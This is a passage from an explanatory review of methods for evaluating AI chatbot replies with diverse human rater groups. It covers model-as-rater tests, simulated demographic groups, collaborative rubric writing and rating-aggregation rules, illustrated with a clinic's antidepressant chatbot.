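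This is fairer than scoring a model against a majority vote, because individual people don't match the majority perfectly either. But the result depends on the task. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) reports a related test in which a model could pass as one of the human raters on film ratings but not on political claims from PolitiFact, a fact-checking site.

Both tests require the same people to rate every item, which is rare in large datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The test repeatedly draws three human ratings for each item, swaps one for the model's rating, and recalculates alpha. The model passes if the data show with enough confidence that the swap raises disagreement (1 minus alpha) by less than 10%. If the human alpha is 0.40, for example, disagreement starts at 0.60 and must stay below 0.66, so alpha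 must stay above 0.34. About 100 items are often enough for the test.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each pairing. Every model passed on a dataset of restaurant reviews, and none passed on a dataset about persuasion.

A model can pass this test and still fail to reflect a minority's judgements, because the test only checks whether the model preserves what the raters have in common. On DICES-350, four models passed when the researchers drew ratings from the whole pool. When they ran the test separately in 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in all of them. The other three failed among Latinx raters. The pooled result is also weak evidence, because each model had several prompts and so several chances to pass. DICES raters agreed only weakly, with an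 alpha of 0.20, the lowest level at which the researchers recommend using the test. In their simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1.

### Simulating a whole group

A more ambitious idea is to have a model predict how a group would respond. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for this in *From Fallback to Frontline*. They asked models what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would find a comment toxic, and compared the predictions with the ratings of at least 50 people from that group. People given the same task predicted less accurately than the models, even when they belonged to the group. A single prediction from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings.

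That is a modest result, because the average of five ratings is a poor estimate of a group's view. If 60% of all women would call a comment toxic, the share among five women will typically miss that figure by about 22 percentage points. Predictions for DICES also got worse as groups became smaller or more specific. People were significantly better than most of the models at predicting how men and non-binary people would differ on each comment, and such differences on individual comments are the main reason to recruit a second group. Letting models reason at length sometimes made their predictions worse, apparently because they began to apply a definition of toxicity instead of estimating how people would react.

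Another common method is to tell the model that it is, say, a 30-year-old Black woman and ask for her rating. Occhipinti and colleagues tested this on 23 open models with ratings of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. Without a description, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated people. Adding a description tended to move the ratings of instruction-tuned models, the kind used in chatbots, closer to those of majority groups and further from those of the minority groups the models were supposed to represent. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, so leading models may do better.

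Language models that simulate a group can also understate how much its members disagree. Four women disagreed sharply about how offensive the Reddit comment was that got the same average score from men and women. But given a woman's profile, Llama 70B assigned a probability of 84% to "not offensive at all" and almost zero to "very offensive".

Researchers disagree about whether models exaggerate the differences between groups or blur them. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% of the variation among simulated people. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) instead found that models often simulated very similar answers for groups that differ substantially in real life.

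Both results could be right if models reduce the variation within groups. For example, two groups might average 3.2 and 2.8 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Group membership then explains about 4% of the variation. A model that simulates averages of 3.1 and 2.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1 halves the gap between the groups, but membership now explains 50% of the variation.

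Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, try to restore the variety of viewpoints. Their method divides a country's population into groups by age, gender and other characteristics relevant to the question, such as religion. A model writes several different viewpoints for each group and predicts how someone with each viewpoint would answer. The method averages these predictions within each group and then across the groups. On survey questions from 131 countries, its predictions were 8.4–26.4% closer to the real answers than those of an earlier method that used one viewpoint per community.

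Giving every group equal weight worked slightly better overall than weighting groups by their share of the population. If the simulations and population shares had both been accurate, weighting by share should have worked better. The shares were rough, because Wu and colleagues multiplied separate figures for each characteristic as if characteristics such as age and religion were unrelated. They also found larger errors for larger groups, whereas Amin and colleagues found larger errors for rarer ones, so we can't yet assume that a simulation will be accurate for a group just because the group is large.

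### When a model can stand in for a group

A simulated group is best used to estimate the average judgement of a broad, well-documented population on the kind of item that researchers have already checked. The evaluator should test the model separately for each group it is meant to represent. Omar and colleagues' method requires at least three people from each group to rate about 100 items, which is a minimum of about 1,200 ratings for four groups. If a group's members agree so little that their alpha is below 0.2, passing the test is only weak evidence that the model represents them.

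The items chosen for this check matter as much as their number. If nearly all of them are replies that everyone likes or everyone hates, a model can pass even if it can't predict how the groups differ. The evaluator should include plenty of replies that are likely to divide people, and have some of those rated by many more than three people per group. On the clinic's figures, having 25 people in each of four groups rate 20 such replies would add 2,000 ratings. For a small evaluation, that removes most of the saving, so simulation makes sense mainly for scoring thousands of further replies.

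Even a model that fails the test can be useful if people correct it. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* uses human ratings to correct errors in the model's average rating for each group. In a simple version, a model predicts that former patients would approve of 70% of 1,000 replies. Former patients then rate a random 100 of these and approve of 58%, where the model had predicted 68%. The evaluator subtracts the 10-point error from 70% and reports 60%. This corrects the average but not the prediction for any particular reply. The method also collects more human ratings from the groups that the model predicts worst. These are often marginalised groups, whose members then do more of the work, and the paper recommends paying them fairly.

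When people have a right to take part, a model's accuracy cannot justify replacing them with it. Amin and colleagues accept that direct participation may matter more than statistical accuracy when the stakes are high. If the clinic replaced its former patients with a model that predicted their ratings perfectly, the patients would lose the chance to change their minds after hearing the psychiatrists' estimate of relapses, or to tell the clinic that it was asking the wrong question.

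## How can several groups write the scoring criteria together?

Former patients can tell the clinic that it is asking the wrong question only if they help choose the questions. Raters who are given a finished rubric cannot do this, however varied the pool. Suppose psychiatrists write three criteria for replies to the sertraline patient: the reply warns against stopping suddenly, tells the patient to involve the prescriber, and gives no instructions for reducing the dose. "Wait for a plan" meets all three, while "Here is how people reduce the dose" meets only the first two. Fifty former patients would give these replies the same marks as fifty psychiatrists, because anyone can see whether a reply contains instructions. The first reply would score three points and the second two, although most former patients in the earlier example preferred the second.

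Now suppose former patients add two criteria: that the reply explains how people usually come off the drug, and that it leaves the decision to the patient. The second reply then wins by four points to three. Raters would agree perfectly under both rubrics, so the evaluator couldn't tell from any agreement statistic what the psychiatrists had left out. Asking raters which reply they prefer avoids this problem because they can all apply their own standards, but the evaluator doesn't learn what those standards are and so has no criteria to give a judge model.

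Experts and lay people write different criteria, as the dietitians and their clients did. Researchers and companies have tried at least four ways of sharing the work of writing a rubric.

| Procedure | Who proposes criteria | Who may change them | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community workshops | Participants, while discussing examples | Researchers, who turn the discussion into yes-or-no criteria | Researchers |
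| Negotiation within a team | Any member of the team | Any member, by submitting a proposal | An administrator, who can see the others' votes |
| Expert standards | Senior experts, in interviews | A small group of experts inside the evaluating organisation | The same organisation, with a larger expert panel for the hardest ratings |
| Public survey | The company, with additions from participants | The company's researchers and language models | The company's internal review |

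### Workshops with the people depicted

For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues asked 27 people what makes an AI-generated image of an object from their own culture acceptable. Ten were blind or partially sighted people in the UK, who discussed guide canes and braille notetakers, which are electronic devices for reading and writing braille. Nine people from Tamil Nadu in southern India discussed a board game and a drum called the mridangam. Eight from neighbouring Kerala discussed a racing boat and the Kasavu saree, which is white with a gold border. In hour-long online workshops, participants said which images could be shown to the public and why, and then listed the features that mattered most.

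The researchers turned these discussions into six rubrics with 48 yes-or-no criteria in total. An image counted as culturally appropriate only if it met every criterion for its object. The researchers also had the language model GPT-4o write a rubric for each object, to compare with the workshop rubrics. GPT-4o's saree rubric was close to the workshop one. But its rubric for the braille notetaker required a screen, which is no use to a blind person, while the workshop rubric ruled screens out. GPT-4o's mridangam rubric left out the black circle on the drumhead that gives the drum its tone.

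A better-informed model might get these facts right. Other criteria were choices that only the participants could make, about how they wanted the world to see them. For example, real notetakers have either an ordinary keyboard or a braille one, and blind participants wanted images to show the braille kind, partly because it fitted their campaign for more public spending on accessible technology.

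When participants disagreed, the researchers decided what to do. Some participants accepted a cane with red tape and others didn't, so the researchers left tape out of the rubric. (GPT-4o's rubric required a red band, which often signals that the user is deaf as well as blind.) Leaving tape out favours the participants who accepted it, because canes with red tape can pass. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that keeping only agreed criteria can reproduce the dominant view.

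They also chose the rule that an image must meet every criterion. When they applied the rubrics to the workshop images, the results matched the participants' majority verdict for more than 80% of the images. This is a weak test because the criteria came from the participants' comments on those same images. The rubrics were also stricter than the participants for five of the six objects. The saree rubric passed 31% of the images, while the participants' majority verdict passed 50%. Part of this gap exists because the researchers counted "needs improvement" as a pass in the Indian workshops.

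Someone who wasn't at a workshop can also interpret its rubric differently from those who were. The researcher who led each workshop and a colleague who hadn't worked with the participants both applied its rubric to 50 new images. For the guide cane, they agreed on only 64% of the images. The colleague would have agreed on 60% by rejecting every image, because the workshop leader passed 40% of them.

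Some of the misunderstandings were simple. One criterion was that the cane must have "sections that are a white color", which the colleague took to mean at least two sections, although one was enough. Another was that a saree must not have "heavy embellishment". Participants had accepted a decorated border and objected only to extra decoration on the body, but the colleague allowed no embellishment at all. The two raters agreed on this criterion for 58% of the images. They still agreed on the overall verdict for 94%, probably because most of the sarees also failed on something else.

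As a judge model, GPT-4o agreed with the workshop leader on 84% of the cane images, more than the colleague did. It did worse than the colleague on the other five objects, and it passed 17% of the boat images, while the workshop leader passed none. Newer models would probably detect the details better, but they would have no more access than the colleague to what participants had said about borders.

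Johnson and colleagues suggest giving raters example images and guidance on borderline cases. Bringing back a few participants to rate new images would also help. Their ratings would show whether an outsider had misread a criterion, and whether the rubric still matched the participants' judgement on images that weren't used to develop it.

### Negotiating criteria inside a team

Workshop participants who disagree with a researcher's summary usually have no way to amend it. In *MultEval*, Chiang, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) describe a web tool that lets every member of an evaluation team propose changes to the scoring criteria. They first interviewed ten people who had worked in such teams, four in industry and six in universities. Specialists supplied requirements, but developers or project leads usually decided which to implement, which can lead a team to measure whatever is easiest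 to automate. One interviewee recalled that the developers "just picked some that they think the LLM could correctly do".

In MultEval, a team member who dislikes a criterion copies it into a private workspace, rewrites it, and runs a judge model on some examples to see which results change. The member then submits the new wording with an example that shows the difference. Colleagues can vote on the proposal, comment on it or submit a rival version, and an administrator accepts or rejects it. The tool keeps the history, so a newcomer can see who changed a criterion and why.

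The tool also suggests what kind of disagreement lies behind a proposal. People may understand the words differently, expect the judge model to apply them differently, have different information, want different outcomes, or have different tastes, which Chiang and colleagues define as different value priorities. When two of the researchers sorted 40 invented proposals into these kinds, their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.48 for meaning, 0.41 for goals, and close to zero for the other three, including −0.09 for taste. They settled their differences by discussion, and a language model then matched the settled labels with alphas between 0.225 and 0.605. The suggestions may help start a conversation, but they aren't reliable enough for a team to decide that a colleague is merely misinformed.

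Four teaching specialists from one university tried the tool for half an hour. They spent the first ten minutes talking through their separate lists and merging them, which removed most of the duplicates. At first they didn't want an administrator, and one said, "we're all equal". The person they eventually chose saw the role as clerical and accepted proposals without reviewing them. One participant estimated that the group had produced seven criteria and that each of them alone would have written two or three.

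The four experts shared a profession and an employer and disagreed about very little, and Chiang and colleagues call the test a best case. It shows that like-minded experts can divide up the writing. It is still unknown whether a former patient could use the same tool to win an argument with a psychiatrist, or with the developer who controls the administrator's account.

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to ordinary practice. One of the researchers spent 12 weeks as a member of a university team building a chatbot to advise instructors on their teaching. The three developers drafted the criteria from online guides to good practice. They found the result too generic, so they held three workshops, each with two teaching experts, who could edit the draft directly.

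The experts made the descriptions fuller and clearer, but their changes were minor. They couldn't see how new wording would alter the judge model's scores, and they often lost track of whether they were assessing the chatbot or the criteria. One asked for the draft in advance, to have time to connect it with their own work. Starting from the developers' draft may also have limited their changes, since people given a finished-looking document tend to correct it rather than ask what is missing.

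The experts' influence shrank further once scoring began. They found it tedious to read and rate whole conversations, so the developers took over, confident that the workshops had taught them how an expert would judge. The developers also discussed which criteria to keep. If nearly every reply scored perfectly on a criterion, they thought it might not be important and tried another. That makes sense for showing a difference between two models, but a criterion such as "protects the instructor's confidentiality" could matter a great deal even if both models always met it. If the developers dropped it, nobody would notice when a later version failed.

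The interviews and the 12-week study reach similar conclusions, but they aren't fully independent. They share two authors, and five of the ten interviewees had evaluated a teaching chatbot, so some of the same people may appear in both. They show how experts can lose control of criteria that rely on their authority, but not how often this happens.

### The case for one expert standard

Negotiation takes time, and it can end in a vague compromise or in whatever the most senior person wanted. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* makes the opposing case, for a single standard that experts write and everyone else applies. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, argue from research on expertise that intuition is trustworthy in fields with regular patterns, where people have had long practice and feedback. They also cite decades of studies in which simple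 rules beat clinicians' unstructured judgement. They conclude that evaluators should turn expert judgement into explicit procedures. Their last argument concerns independence: companies can't credibly grade their own models, and regulators seldom know enough to write the criteria. (Their own organisation, Forum AI, builds evaluations of this kind.)

Senior experts first judge the same AI outputs and explain their reasoning in interviews. A small group inside the organisation looks for reasoning that recurs across the interviews and drafts standards from it. The group then revises the draft until outside experts can apply it consistently. A largely separate pool of experts uses the standards to rate model outputs. If two of them disagree, a senior expert chooses the label, and if the same standard keeps causing disagreement, the organisation rewrites it. Once the standards are final, engineers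 may adjust the judge model to fit the experts' labels, but they may not change the standards to suit the model.

Forum AI tried this on AI answers about the news. In the final test, two experts who hadn't helped write the standards rated about 100 to 160 items for each question. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.83 on the type of source an answer cited, 0.69 on whether the source was state-controlled, 0.72 on whether the answer was politically neutral, and 0.65 on which way the non-neutral answers leaned. The last figure is just under the conventional minimum of 0.67. Neutrality is especially contested, so 0.72 is a good result and supports the claim that a detailed common standard can make expert ratings consistent.

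It doesn't show that the standard is right. One of the standard's rules is that refusing a user's request to argue for a position counts as a failure of neutrality. Somebody who thinks a neutral assistant should stay out of such arguments could apply this rule correctly every time and still reject it. Goldfarb and colleagues say they don't claim to have the only or the best definition. Their argument from expertise also fits neutrality less well than medicine. A doctor eventually learns whether the patient recovered, but it's hard to say how an editor would learn whether last year's coverage was neutral.

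Two coding agents, given a minimal description of the task, wrote their own rubrics for source quality. Their agreement with the experts about which sources were bad, on a chance-corrected scale like alpha, was 0.03 and 0.30, compared with 0.79 for the judge model that used the experts' standards. So a capable model doesn't arrive at this panel's standard on its own. This comparison has a similar limit, because a second panel of equally qualified experts might not arrive at that standard either. Goldfarb and colleagues list that as an open question.

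Goldfarb and colleagues use the term "reasonable pluralism" for cases where experts disagree deeply and neither side has misunderstood the task. They send these cases to a larger group of experts and take a majority vote if that group can't agree. Each case still ends up with a single gold label, whereas Rawls treated reasonable pluralism as a reason not to impose one side's view on everyone. They plan to mark such cases as ambiguous in future, which would be closer to Rawls's idea.

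A panel of psychiatrists and pharmacists could write clear, consistent standards for the sertraline chatbot and still omit both of the former patients' criteria. The method does not require these omissions. The clinic could interview people who have come off antidepressants as experts on that experience, and let them help draft the standards.

### Criteria from a thousand people

A company whose chatbot serves the general public can't hold a workshop for everyone. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries gave their views on how the company's models should behave. About a third lived in the US, and all of them could read English. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible replies to each, and explained the ranking.

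OpenAI compared these preferences with its Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave. It had GPT-5 rank the same replies according to the Spec, and people agreed with those rankings about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate how closely the Spec matches people's preferences. OpenAI points out that GPT-5 had already learned from human preferences, so it may have ranked some replies highly because people tend to like them and not because they follow the Spec. The largest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

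*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same participants also helped to write criteria. For each prompt, they rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10. A positive rating meant that the reply should do what the criterion described, a negative rating meant that it should avoid it, and the size showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also add their own criteria. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

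The participants weren't negotiating, because nobody saw what anyone else had written. Each added criterion therefore has one rating, from its author. To score a model's reply, Hitzig and colleagues give each criterion a weight:

weight = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

A ready-made criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average gets a weight of 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one person wrote and rated at 10 gets the same weight. The formula gives weight to an idea that only one person proposed, but it doesn't account for whether the other 15 would have welcomed or hated it. A second round, in which participants rated each other's criteria, would have shown what they thought.

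The data has two versions. The full version keeps criteria that contradict each other. The core version has up to four criteria per prompt, which a language model, with human review, merges and selects for high ratings and compatibility. One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. In the full version, one criterion is that the model should keep to those advantages without moral or religious commentary, another is that it should include relevant Islamic context, and a third is that it should cover the effects on gender equality. The core version keeps gender equality and leaves out religion. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the core version often reflects the dominant views in their sample, and anyone who downloads only that version won't see whose views were left out.

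In a follow-up with 982 people and 140 of the prompts, participants preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This held for both newcomers and people who had helped write the criteria. The scores predicted the whole group's average ranking better, ordering about three in four pairs of replies correctly. Criteria written by a crowd can therefore describe what the crowd wants on average but still predict poorly what one member wants.

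### Is consultation without power just decoration?

In all four procedures, someone other than the participants can make the final decision. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), a classic essay on town planning, classed consultation as a form of tokenism because those in charge may listen and then do as they like. Johnson and colleagues cite the essay and describe their own workshops as consultation. The best way to test whether a consultation is tokenism is to look at what the participants changed.

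OpenAI's survey led to small changes in its Model Spec. The company says it adopted some proposals, postponed others and set others aside. According to a news summary, LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the adopted changes clarified that models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the subject. OpenAI refused a request with substantial support for more tailored political content, because somebody could use it to target individuals on a large scale. Participants' request for erotica for consenting adults also had substantial support, but OpenAI postponed it until it had done more research and product development.

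OpenAI distinguishes a clarification, which rewords the Spec in line with its existing principles, from a change of principle. In the examples LLMBase names, OpenAI adopted participants' preferences when the Spec's principles already supported them, but did not when that would have meant allowing something it had decided against.

The refusal on political content may still have been right. Participants judged single replies, and had no reason to think about a campaign sending a million different messages to a million voters. Those voters have a claim to protection, and OpenAI didn't ask anyone in the survey to speak for them. But OpenAI could have described this risk to the participants and asked them to choose again. Instead, its internal reviewers both identified the risk and decided that it outweighed what participants wanted. The company also didn't show participants the final proposals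 to check that it had understood their views.

So the survey had some influence, and the public dataset lets outsiders see where OpenAI and the participants differ. But it falls well short of giving participants control, because OpenAI can decline to follow the results. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* therefore overstates the public's role when it says that mechanisms like collective alignment "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used".

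The workshops on cultural objects changed the content of the criteria much more. Blind participants ruled out a feature that GPT-4o had required, and added preferences that no reference photograph could have supplied. However, Johnson and colleagues didn't also score the new images with GPT-4o's rubrics, so their study doesn't show how many verdicts the participants' criteria changed. They also warn that taking part may bring a community no visible benefit, such as better images from the models people use. They paid participants £75 in the UK and 500 rupees, or about £5, in India.

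The criticism that stakeholder involvement is decorative fits the teaching chatbot best. The developers used the scores to decide how to improve the model, so the criteria had an effect, but the teaching experts had changed little more than the wording of those criteria. Anyone who later heard that the experts had "co-developed" the rubric would probably imagine a larger role. The experts on Forum AI's panels have far more power because the standards come from their reasoning, but news readers have no part in writing those standards.

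Handing over every decision would be a mistake too. The researchers recruited the 27 workshop participants largely through their own networks, and the participants can't speak for everyone in Kerala or every blind person in the UK. Pharmacists still need to make the final decisions on doses, and a clinic that will be held responsible for the chatbot's mistakes needs some power to refuse.

The clinic can limit that power before anyone writes a criterion. It could promise that former patients will decide how to judge whether a reply respects their choice, that pharmacists will decide what counts as a correct dose, and that it will veto a criterion only for a reason it is willing to publish. It should then show both groups the finished rubric with a few scored replies, while there is still time to change it. If the clinic had vetoed "explains how people usually come off the drug", the former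 patients would at least know why, and others could judge whether the reason was good.

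## How can several groups' ratings be combined into one label?

Groups that apply the same criteria can still disagree about the label. Suppose the clinic has three possible answers to the sertraline patient and wants to record one as the best. Answer A is warm and short but says little about withdrawal. Answer B tells the patient to wait for a doctor's plan. Answer C explains in detail how people usually reduce the dose. The table uses invented numbers to show what share of each group approves of each answer.

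| Group | Share of the rater pool | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 70% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Patients | 20% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Clinicians | 10% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

### Seven rules for the same ratings

The next table shows the results of applying seven aggregation rules to these numbers. For the last two rules, the clinicians' approval counts as a judgement of safety and the patients' approval as a judgement of usefulness.

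| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Approved" if over half of all raters approve | Approved | Approved | Approved | None |
| Pooled mean | 0.7 × crowdworkers + 0.2 × patients + 0.1 × clinicians | 0.63 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.75 | 0.42 + 0.14 + 0.06 = 0.62 | 0.35 + 0.18 + 0.055 = 0.585 | A |
| Population weights | 0.3 × crowdworkers + 0.6 × patients + 0.1 × clinicians | 0.27 + 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.59 | 0.18 + 0.42 + 0.06 = 0.66 | 0.15 + 0.54 + 0.055 = 0.745 | C |
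| Equal group weights | (crowdworkers + patients + clinicians) ÷ 3 | 1.60 ÷ 3 = 0.53 | 1.90 ÷ 3 = 0.63 | 1.95 ÷ 3 = 0.65 | C |
| Worst-off group | Lowest of the three approvals | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 | B |
| Clinicians' veto on safety | Pooled mean, or 0 if clinicians are below 0.5 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.585 | B |
| Divided criteria | 0.5 × clinicians (safety) + 0.5 × patients (usefulness) | 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.35 | 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65 | 0.275 + 0.45 = 0.725 | C |

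**Majority vote** suits questions with one right answer that most raters can find. In this example, it gives A the same label as B, although 80% of clinicians reject A. It is also unreliable with few raters. If the clinic drew five raters at random from this pool, their majority would approve A about 90% of the time but C only 66%.

**The pooled mean** reflects the size of each majority and counts every rater equally, but each group's weight depends on how many of its members the clinic recruited. Even if every clinician rejected A and approved B, A would still win by 0.73 to 0.66, so the clinicians' ratings can't affect the choice.

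**Population weights** replace each group's share of the pool with its share of the population the evaluator wants to represent. The row above assumes that 60% of the chatbot's users are patients, 30% are other members of the public and 10% are clinicians. If the clinic wanted to represent a whole country, with shares of 9%, 90% and 1%, A would win with 0.86. Both calculations assume that crowdworkers judge as the general public would. Wu and Bodhwani add that the formula works only if everybody belongs to exactly one group, but a clinician who takes sertraline belongs to two.

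**Equal group weights** stop a large group from outweighing a small one. In this pool, each clinician counts as much as seven crowdworkers. But the result depends on how the evaluator divides raters into groups. If the clinic split its clinicians into psychiatrists and pharmacists with identical views, B and C would tie at 0.625. Adding family doctors as another group with those views would make B the winner. Small groups also make the result noisy. C leads B by 1.7 percentage points, but with 100 raters in total, the standard error of that lead is about 9 points if people's ratings of the two answers are unrelated.

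**The worst-off group's score** is the lowest score any group gives an answer, and the answer with the highest such score ranks first. The other groups' scores don't count, so an answer with 0.61 from all three groups would beat one with 0.60 from clinicians and 1.00 from both other groups. If one group is much stricter than the others throughout, its scores determine every comparison.

**A veto** prevents popularity from making up for a dangerous mistake. Its effect depends on the cut-off, since a cut-off of 0.58 would exclude C as well as A. It also depends on chance. If 55% of all clinicians would pass C, a panel of ten would still give it fewer than five votes about 26% of the time. Wu and Bodhwani recommend reporting who sets such limits and whether the limits suppress some populations' views more than others'.

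**Dividing the criteria** lets each group judge what it knows best. But crowdworkers now have no say, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give safety relative to usefulness. C wins unless safety gets more than 80% of the weight. The criteria also usually overlap. For example, instructions for reducing a dose aren't safe if patients can't follow them.

The groups could set the weights of the criteria together. *A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (2026) proposes this formula:

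weight of a criterion = sum over groups of (importance of the group × weight the group gives the criterion)

According to the paper, no group can dominate unless its importance explicitly gives it more authority. That holds only if every group has the same total weight to distribute. Otherwise, a group that gives each criterion a 10 would have ten times the influence of a group that gives each a 1.

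*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) avoids this by putting everyone's weights on a common scale before averaging them. Ranking outcomes by the averaged weights is then the same as ranking them by people's average score, which is the utilitarian rule. The choice of scale still affects the result. Suppose one person cares only about safety and another cares equally about safety and usefulness. If each person's weights must add up to 1, safety gets 75% of the combined weight. If the squares of each person's weights must add up to 1, as in the transplant paper, safety gets 71%.

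Arithmetic can't show which rule is right, because the rules differ on whose judgement should count. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) studies language models that recommend one option to two people with different tastes. It distinguishes applying a rule correctly from having the authority to choose it. A model that recommends a single option without being told which rule to use has made that choice for its users, and so has an evaluator who publishes one score without saying how they weighted the groups.

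The choice matters more when the evaluator reuses the rule. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) points out that people should judge a reusable rule by how it treats them over the whole sequence of decisions. Clinicians might accept losing on one item, but under the pooled mean's weights they would lose on every item where crowdworkers had a strong preference, including those where clinicians knew of a danger.

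### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

The Dawid-Skene model, which estimates one true label per item together with each rater's reliability, doesn't use groups at all. It gives more influence to raters who seem reliable, and it assumes that each rater has a fixed probability of giving each answer when a particular label is true. These probabilities form the rater's confusion matrix. A common way to fit the model has four steps:

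1. Take the majority vote on each item as a first guess at its true label.
2. Compare each rater's answers with those guesses to estimate the rater's confusion matrix.
3. Use the matrices to recalculate how probable each label is for each item.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The third step uses this formula, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(true label is *c*) ∝ (how common *c* is overall) × (product over raters of the probability that each would give their actual answer if *c* were true)

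Suppose three crowdworkers approve an answer, two clinicians reject it, and both labels are equally common. If all five raters are right 85% of the time, the probability that "approve" is the true label is 85%. If the clinicians are instead right only 60% of the time, the probability rises to 99%. If the crowdworkers are right 70% of the time and the clinicians 95%, the probability is only 3%. The model can therefore choose the label given by a reliable minority, which majority vote never does.

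The Dawid-Skene method is useful for factual questions. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters, two of them adversarial, on a task where every item had a correct label. With three raters per item, Dawid-Skene recovered 88.2% of the labels, compared with 81.2% for majority vote. Without the adversarial raters, its advantage over majority vote shrank to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

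On questions of value, the same procedure can treat a principled minority as bad raters. Suppose clinicians reject four in ten of the replies that crowdworkers approve, because those replies don't mention relapse. Crowdworkers are 70% of the pool, so the model's first labels mostly match their ratings, and the clinicians seem to make many mistakes. The model then gives the clinicians less weight, which moves the next labels even closer to the crowdworkers' view. It uses only the ratings, so it can't distinguish a clinician who disagrees for a reason from a careless rater who disagrees equally often.

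Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, ran Dawid-Skene on samples of 3 to 20 ratings per conversation from the DICES safety data. The model gave one label a probability above 99% for 98% of conversations in DICES-350 and for 92% in the larger set of 990. It also estimated that raters recognised a truly safe conversation only 50–61% of the time. Kohli interprets this as the model treating legitimate disagreement as incompetence.

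Collecting more ratings barely improved the results from Dawid-Skene. Kohli measured the distance between each method's results and the full pool's split of votes, where 0 means identical. When the sample grew from 3 to 20 ratings per conversation in DICES-350, the distance fell from 0.055 to 0.006 for simple vote shares, but only from 0.119 to 0.106 for Dawid-Skene.

Kohli accepts that this comparison is unfair to Dawid-Skene if each conversation really is either safe or unsafe, because the model isn't designed to reproduce a split vote. The experiment also didn't examine whose opinions the model discounted.

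*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) used simulated ratings to test how combining ratings affects a minority group. It simulated 150 raters, 80% in one group and 20% in another, and the groups' true opinions differed on some of the 500 items. Each item got five ratings, some of them random. Majority vote, Dawid-Skene and related methods recovered the larger group's opinions well, but became less accurate for the smaller group as the number of items the groups disagreed on grew.

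The NUTMEG model assumes that each item has one true label per group, rather than one for everyone, and still estimates how often each rater answers at random. It recovered most of both groups' opinions. Its estimates of raters' competence correlated with the real values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE, which assumes a single true label per item.

The simulation favoured NUTMEG because both assume that everyone in a group has the same opinion. In the clinic's pool, patients split evenly over answer A, so NUTMEG would have to count half of them as wrong. NUTMEG also needs many ratings per item when a group is small. When the smaller group was 30% of the pool, five ratings per item gave 92% accuracy for its opinions, but a group of 10%, like the clinicians, would have needed more than 15. On real data, models trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's judgements of politeness better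 than models trained on majority labels, but there was no significant difference for offensiveness.

The harm these methods do depends on how many minority votes are real opinions. *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices* (2024) had an expert and the language model GPT-3.5 examine a sample of minority votes from two datasets, and concluded that most were valid. This is some evidence against treating dissent as noise, but it relies heavily on one expert's view of which opinions are valid.

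### STABLEVAL and partial credit

Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, keep Dawid-Skene's confusion matrices but don't force every item into one label. They give each item partial credit:

credit = sum over quality levels of (probability of the level × value of the level)

Suppose the model estimates that a reply has a 60% chance of being correct (worth 1 point), a 30% chance of being partly correct (worth 0.5) and a 10% chance of being wrong (worth 0). With a single label, the reply would count as correct and get 1 point, while STABLEVAL gives it 0.75. A system's score is the average number of points its replies get.

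The aim is a ranking that doesn't change much when some raters are missing. Bonagiri and colleagues repeatedly removed raters at random from four datasets and measured how far each system's rank moved. One dataset was MT-Bench, in which 65 people had compared answers from six older chatbots. On MT-Bench, the standard deviation of a chatbot's rank averaged 0.26 places with majority vote, 0.22 with Dawid-Skene and 0.20 with STABLEVAL. With all raters included, STABLEVAL and majority vote put the six chatbots in the same order.

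The other datasets offer less support. Two compared only two systems each, and no method ever changed their order. The last had 78 ratings from two experts, and STABLEVAL was slightly less stable on it than the other methods (0.59 against 0.50).

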